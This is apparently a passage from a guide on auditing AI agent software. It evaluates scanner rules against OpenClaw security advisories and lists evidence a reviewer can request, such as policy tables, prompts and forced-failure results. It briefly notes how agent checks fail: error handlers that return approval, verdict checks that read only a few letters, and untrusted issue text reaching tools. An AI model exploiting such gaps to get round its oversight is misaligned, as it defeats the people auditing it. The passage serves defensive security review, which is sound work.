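Automated tools can do part of a reviewer's reading. The best-documented attempt for agents is ClawAudit, the scanning rules behind the Buffalo audit of OpenClaw, which Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026. It has 47 rules for Semgrep, which compares code with patterns, and 30 for CodeQL, which turns a program into a searchable database. One Semgrep rule looks for the pattern behind the flaw with folder names. It flags text that includes a variable with a name like `workspaceDir` or `projectRoot`, unless the text passes through a function that cleans it. A CodeQL rule looks for file paths built from variables with names like `input` or `filename`, in functions that never check whether the path stays inside the permitted folder.

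To test the rules, the researchers started with 602 OpenClaw advisories published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They excluded 130 because they couldn't find the change that fixed the flaw, and 26 because the change involved no code that the scanners could read. They split the remaining 446 by date, using the 229 from before 1 April to write the rules and the 217 later ones for a single test at the end. A split by date is stricter than a random one because people would also use the rules to look for future flaws with knowledge of past ones.

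| Scanner | Later advisories detected with standard rules | With ClawAudit's rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

A scanner's recall is the share of known flaws it detects. The recall of ClawAudit's rules on later advisories was within four percentage points of their recall on earlier ones, so the rules don't seem to be merely fitted to old cases.

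The counting method inflates these figures. An advisory counts as detected if the scanner raises at least one alarm in any file that the fix changed. If a fix adds a missing permission check to a long file, and the scanner reports only an unrelated line that writes to a log, that still counts as a detection. If a fix changed three files and each had, say, a 20% chance of containing an unrelated alarm, the scanner would "detect" 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of such flaws by luck.

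The researchers matched by file because a fix often moves code or adds a check some distance from the faulty line, so matching by line would miss correct alarms. Matching by file can also undercount, if the scanner finds the real cause in a file that the fix didn't change. They applied the same lenient matching to the standard rules, which makes the comparison fairer than the absolute figures.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because a scanner that raises more alarms will match more advisories by chance. On the OpenClaw code of 5 June, CodeQL raised 216 alarms with the standard rules that finished running, and 3,756 with ClawAudit's added. The extra alarms alone may therefore explain some of the rise in recall, but not all of it, since the gains differ by type of flaw. With CodeQL, recall reached 87% for flaws in which a link leads to a file outside the permitted folder, but only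 50% for incomplete lists of forbidden items. These percentages are rough because there were only about 15 advisories of each type.

Most of the alarms the researchers checked were false. They drew 25 from each scanner's output on the current code, and a single reviewer judged three in each group to be real, or 6 of 50 overall. An alarm counted as real if the code matched the pattern described by the rule, whether or not anyone could exploit it. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 24%. It may well be nearer the bottom of that range, because the researchers spread the sample across the rules, and the rules that raised the most alarms produced no real findings. At ten minutes per alarm, examining one scanner's output of roughly 3,500 would take almost 600 hours.

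All six real findings came from narrow rules. One looks for permission checks that allow access by default, and another for a sandbox that is off by default. The maintainers could run a few such rules on every change and keep the broad ones for an occasional audit. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* suggests two more candidates: error-handling code that returns an approval, and code that checks only the first few letters of a verdict. These patterns would match the faults in Gemini CLI and STORM.

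### What a scanner can't judge

Scanners are bad at finding flaws that depend on what somebody intended. If a list of forbidden commands lacks an entry, the code looks like correct code, and only a person or document that specifies the full list can reveal the gap. Similarly, a function that opens any conversation by its number is correct in a program with one user, but in a program with many it is a serious flaw because users can open conversations they don't own. Scanners also generally can't identify which pieces of text are secret.

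A policy table supplies some of that missing information. A checker can use it to verify that text from the "issues" row never reaches the file tool without an endorsement. But a checker that takes the table as given can't determine whether project files should have been labelled "trusted", or whether the build agent's logs contain text by contributors.

A scan can also fail to give an answer. On the current OpenClaw code, 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard queries each failed to finish within four hours, including those for command injection and request forgery. A report that lists no command injection may therefore mean only that the query did not finish. A reviewer should treat an unfinished query like any other check that timed out.

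### What a reviewer should ask to see

Someone who reviews the issue-sorting agent from outside should ask for evidence as well as the table, because a table can describe a program that doesn't exist. These requests cover most of what can go wrong:

- **A complete prompt from a recent run, with a row for every line.** The reviewer should choose the run, since the developers may pick one in which the inventory works.
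- **The history of the table.** A label that somebody raised from untrusted to trusted just before a release deserves a question.
- **The results of the forced failures.** They should show that each fault occurred and how often the sink ran, not just that the tests passed.
- **All exemptions and switches that weaken a check.** The list should include any agent still in dry-run mode.
- **Several endorsements.** The reviewer can compare the stated purpose of each with what the agent did.
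- **The queries that the scanner did not finish.**

The reviewer can also choose a check at random and ask the maintainers to disconnect it while the agent runs on a test copy of the project. If Ruth and Emil correctly predict from the table what the agent will do, the row is probably accurate. If they have to read the code to find out, the table needs work even if the agent behaves safely.
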